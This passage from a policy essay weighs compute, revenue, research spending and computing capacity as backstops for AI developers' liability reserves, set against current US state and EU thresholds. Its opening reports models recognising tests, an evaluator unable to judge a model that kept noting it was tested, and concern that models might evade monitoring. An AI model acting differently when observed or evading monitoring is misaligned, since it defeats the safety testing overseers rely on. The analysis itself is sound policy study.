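Other evidence suggests that models notice tests without being prompted to. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Such figures are a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They also cite several studies in which altering a model's internal representation of being in a test changed its behaviour on safety questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned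 being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

A developer could benefit from this problem without being dishonest. Suppose it trains a model until the model stops misbehaving in tests. The measured risk falls whether the model has become safer or has just become better at recognising tests.

METR was partly reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI detected and reported it. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, since the model might have learned to evade monitoring. If a developer's reserve shrank whenever testers found less misbehaviour, a model that evaded monitoring would reduce the reserve.

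A crude measure of a developer's size, such as its revenue or electricity bill, could limit the damage from all three kinds of error, because an AI model cannot lower it by recognising a test. Similarly, a bank cannot lower its total exposure by estimating a low risk of default.

### The quantities that trigger duties today

Governments already use some crude quantities to decide which developers must follow their AI laws:

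| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, with extra duties above $500 million of yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Similar |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The same | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| European Union's AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Evaluate and attack-test models, and report serious incidents |

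California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's law and most of the Illinois law take effect in January 2027. New York originally defined large developers by their spending on computing for training. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue threshold. Under the European rules, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Mehta notes that models built only for internal use remain largely outside these rules.

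None of the duties in the table requires a developer to have money available for victims. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer followed its safety framework, not its ability to pay for an accident. Fines are also small. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. Bills in Congress would add federal duties such as audits and tests before release, but Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says none has become law.

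A measure that works as a threshold may work badly as the basis for a reserve. A threshold only has to separate large developers from small ones, so a company with 100 times the threshold revenue has no reason to dispute the exact amount. If the reserve rose with every dollar of revenue or unit of computing, all developers would gain by reporting less.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An outsider can estimate it from the number and type of chips and how long they ran, and check the estimate against a cloud provider's records.

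Deciding which computing counts toward a model's training total is harder than adding it up. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing that another model used to write the training data. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the main training run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on later reinforcement learning and 1 × 10²⁵ on producing training data. The total exceeds the American threshold of 10²⁶ only if it includes the operations spent on producing data. California's law counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but its definition does not mention the production of data (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

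A developer can also get similar capabilities from less training, for example by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. New York's original law counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended definition seems to have dropped this clause, since the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) mentions only the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

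Another way is to let a model compute for longer each time somebody uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasoned before answering. It beat many larger models at programming, though its training almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. If so, a reserve proportional to each model's training compute would have fallen when OpenAI moved to the better model, without OpenAI having to evade any rule.

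A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be far behind the frontier. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. That should help keep the threshold up to date, but a threshold based on training compute would still miss models like GPT-5.

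### Revenue

Auditors already check revenue, and it is hard to hide. California, New York and Illinois count affiliated companies' revenue toward the $500 million threshold, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving sales to a subsidiary.

A reserve based on a whole group's revenue could be far out of proportion to its AI business. Suppose a group earns $400 billion from shops and advertising and $5 billion from AI. An 8 percent reserve would be $32.4 billion if the law counted all the group's revenue and $0.4 billion if it counted only AI revenue. The second figure is more sensible, but the group could reduce it by including an AI assistant in its other products at no extra charge.

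Revenue would also be a poor backstop for Chatwell's reserve, because his risk-weighted charge is a percentage of revenue. Internal use and price cuts would make both the charge and the backstop too low.

### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which applies to a company and all its risky activities instead of to individual models. They would use spending to decide which companies the law covers, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They argue that such spending changes more slowly than the technology, and that many dangers come from the company as a whole, such as poor protection against theft or sabotage by an employee.

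They reject dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation, partly because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. The same argument applies to a risk-weighted reserve, since a test that revealed a new danger would increase the required reserve. A reserve based on spending would not depend on test results, so it would not discourage testing.

A measure based on research spending would cover internal models and companies that have not sold anything yet. A regulator could take most of the figures from audited accounts, but it would have to decide which projects count as advanced AI. A developer might report some research costs as the cost of running its products, or divide its research between companies. If two companies each spent $600 million, neither would reach Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. They propose combining companies under common control, as banking regulation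 does, and expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

A charge based on spending takes little account of efficiency. A developer that copies a rival's methods may build an equally dangerous model for a tenth of the cost, and it would then face a tenth of the charge. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough once dangerous capabilities spread to companies behind the frontier.

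### Total computing capacity

A regulator could instead count all the AI computing power that a developer owns or rents, which is the closest equivalent to a bank's total exposure. The count would include training, internal use and service to customers, so a developer could not lower it by using less computing to train its models and more to run them. If each answer took twice as much computing, the developer would need about twice the capacity to serve the same customers.

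Capacity is also fairly easy to check, because contracts with other companies cover most of it. A regulator could compare a developer's figures with those of its chip suppliers, cloud providers and electricity companies. A developer would usually need help from one of these companies to understate its capacity substantially.

Corporate structure is a bigger problem. A developer could license its model to a cloud company, which would run it for customers on the cloud company's chips. If the law counted only the developer's chips, the developer's measured capacity would fall even if just as many people used the model. The law would have to count the cloud company's chips as the developer's, at least while they ran its model. That would be harder if the developer published the model for anyone to download, because it might not know who was using it. A developer could also let short-term chip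 rentals lapse before a reporting date, much as banks shrink their balance sheets at the end of a quarter, so a regulator should use an average over time.

Total computing capacity doesn't measure what the computers are used for. A reserve based on it would be larger for a company that answers millions of harmless questions than for a small laboratory whose only model could help design a virus. The leverage ratio has a similar flaw, but economists could at least check it against hundreds of bank failures. Nobody knows how closely computing capacity is related to the harm an AI developer might cause.

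Of the four quantities, total capacity and research spending look most useful as backstops, because neither shrinks when a developer cuts its prices, keeps a model internal or gets a better test result. Training compute is still a reasonable way to decide which models to examine more closely.

### An illustrative combined rule

The simplest way to combine a risk-weighted charge with a flat one is to require whichever is larger:

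Reserve = larger of (tier percentage × revenue) and (flat percentage × revenue)

The following numbers are an illustration, not a proposal from any of the sources. Suppose a developer has 60 billion dollars of revenue and the flat rate is 8 percent:

| Tier percentage | Risk-weighted charge | Flat charge | Required reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.0bn | $4.8bn | $4.8bn |
| 8% | $4.8bn | $4.8bn | $4.8bn |
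| 12% | $7.2bn | $4.8bn | $7.2bn |
| 20% | $12.0bn | $4.8bn | $12.0bn |

If the developer claims its models belong at 5 percent, it needs 4.8 billion instead of 3.0 billion. The extra 1.8 billion is available to victims even if the developer chose favourable tests, the tests were faulty, or the models detected that they were being tested.

The flat charge does less to discourage a false claim. If the correct figure is 20 percent, claiming 5 percent would save the developer 9.0 billion without the flat charge and 7.2 billion with it, so the charge removes only a fifth of the saving. To remove half, the rate would have to be 12.5 percent, but a developer whose correct figure was 5 percent would then need two and a half times the reserve that its risk justified.

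An equivalent of the output floor could offer more protection in this case. Suppose an independent assessor, using a standard table, puts the developer at 20 percent. A floor of 72.5 percent of that figure would keep the developer's own estimate from falling below 14.5 percent, or 8.7 billion dollars. This would work only if the assessor was right. If the models' behavior had misled the assessor as well, the flat charge would be the only remaining protection.

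The flat charge also gives safer developers a reason to take more risk. Suppose a developer at 5 percent could earn an extra 50 million dollars a year by giving its AI agents more freedom, but doing so would move it to 8 percent. Under the risk-weighted charge alone, its reserve would rise from 3.0 to 4.8 billion. On the earlier assumption that locked money costs 6 percent a year, this would cost 108 million a year, so the developer would lose money. Under the combined rule, the reserve stays at 4.8 billion and the developer keeps almost all of the 50 million. Banks bound by the leverage ratio have the same incentive.

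For the same reason, a developer at 8 percent would have no financial incentive to pay for safety work that would lower its figure to 5 percent. Without the flat charge, it would gain from any such work that cost less than 108 million a year.

Both charges in this version also depend on revenue. If the developer cut its prices by 40 percent and sold the same amount, the flat charge would fall from 4.8 billion to about 2.9 billion.

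A flat charge on research spending would avoid this. If the developer spends 24 billion a year on research and the rate is 20 percent, the charge is again 4.8 billion, and the price cut would not change it. A startup with no revenue that spends 3 billion on research would need 600 million, whereas a charge on revenue would require nothing.

This version would make safety research slightly more expensive, because it counts as research spending. An extra $1 billion of safety research would add $200 million to the reserve, which would cost about $12 million a year. A regulator could exempt safety research, but developers would then have a reason to label more of their work as safety research. Avoiding that is probably worth the $12 million a year.
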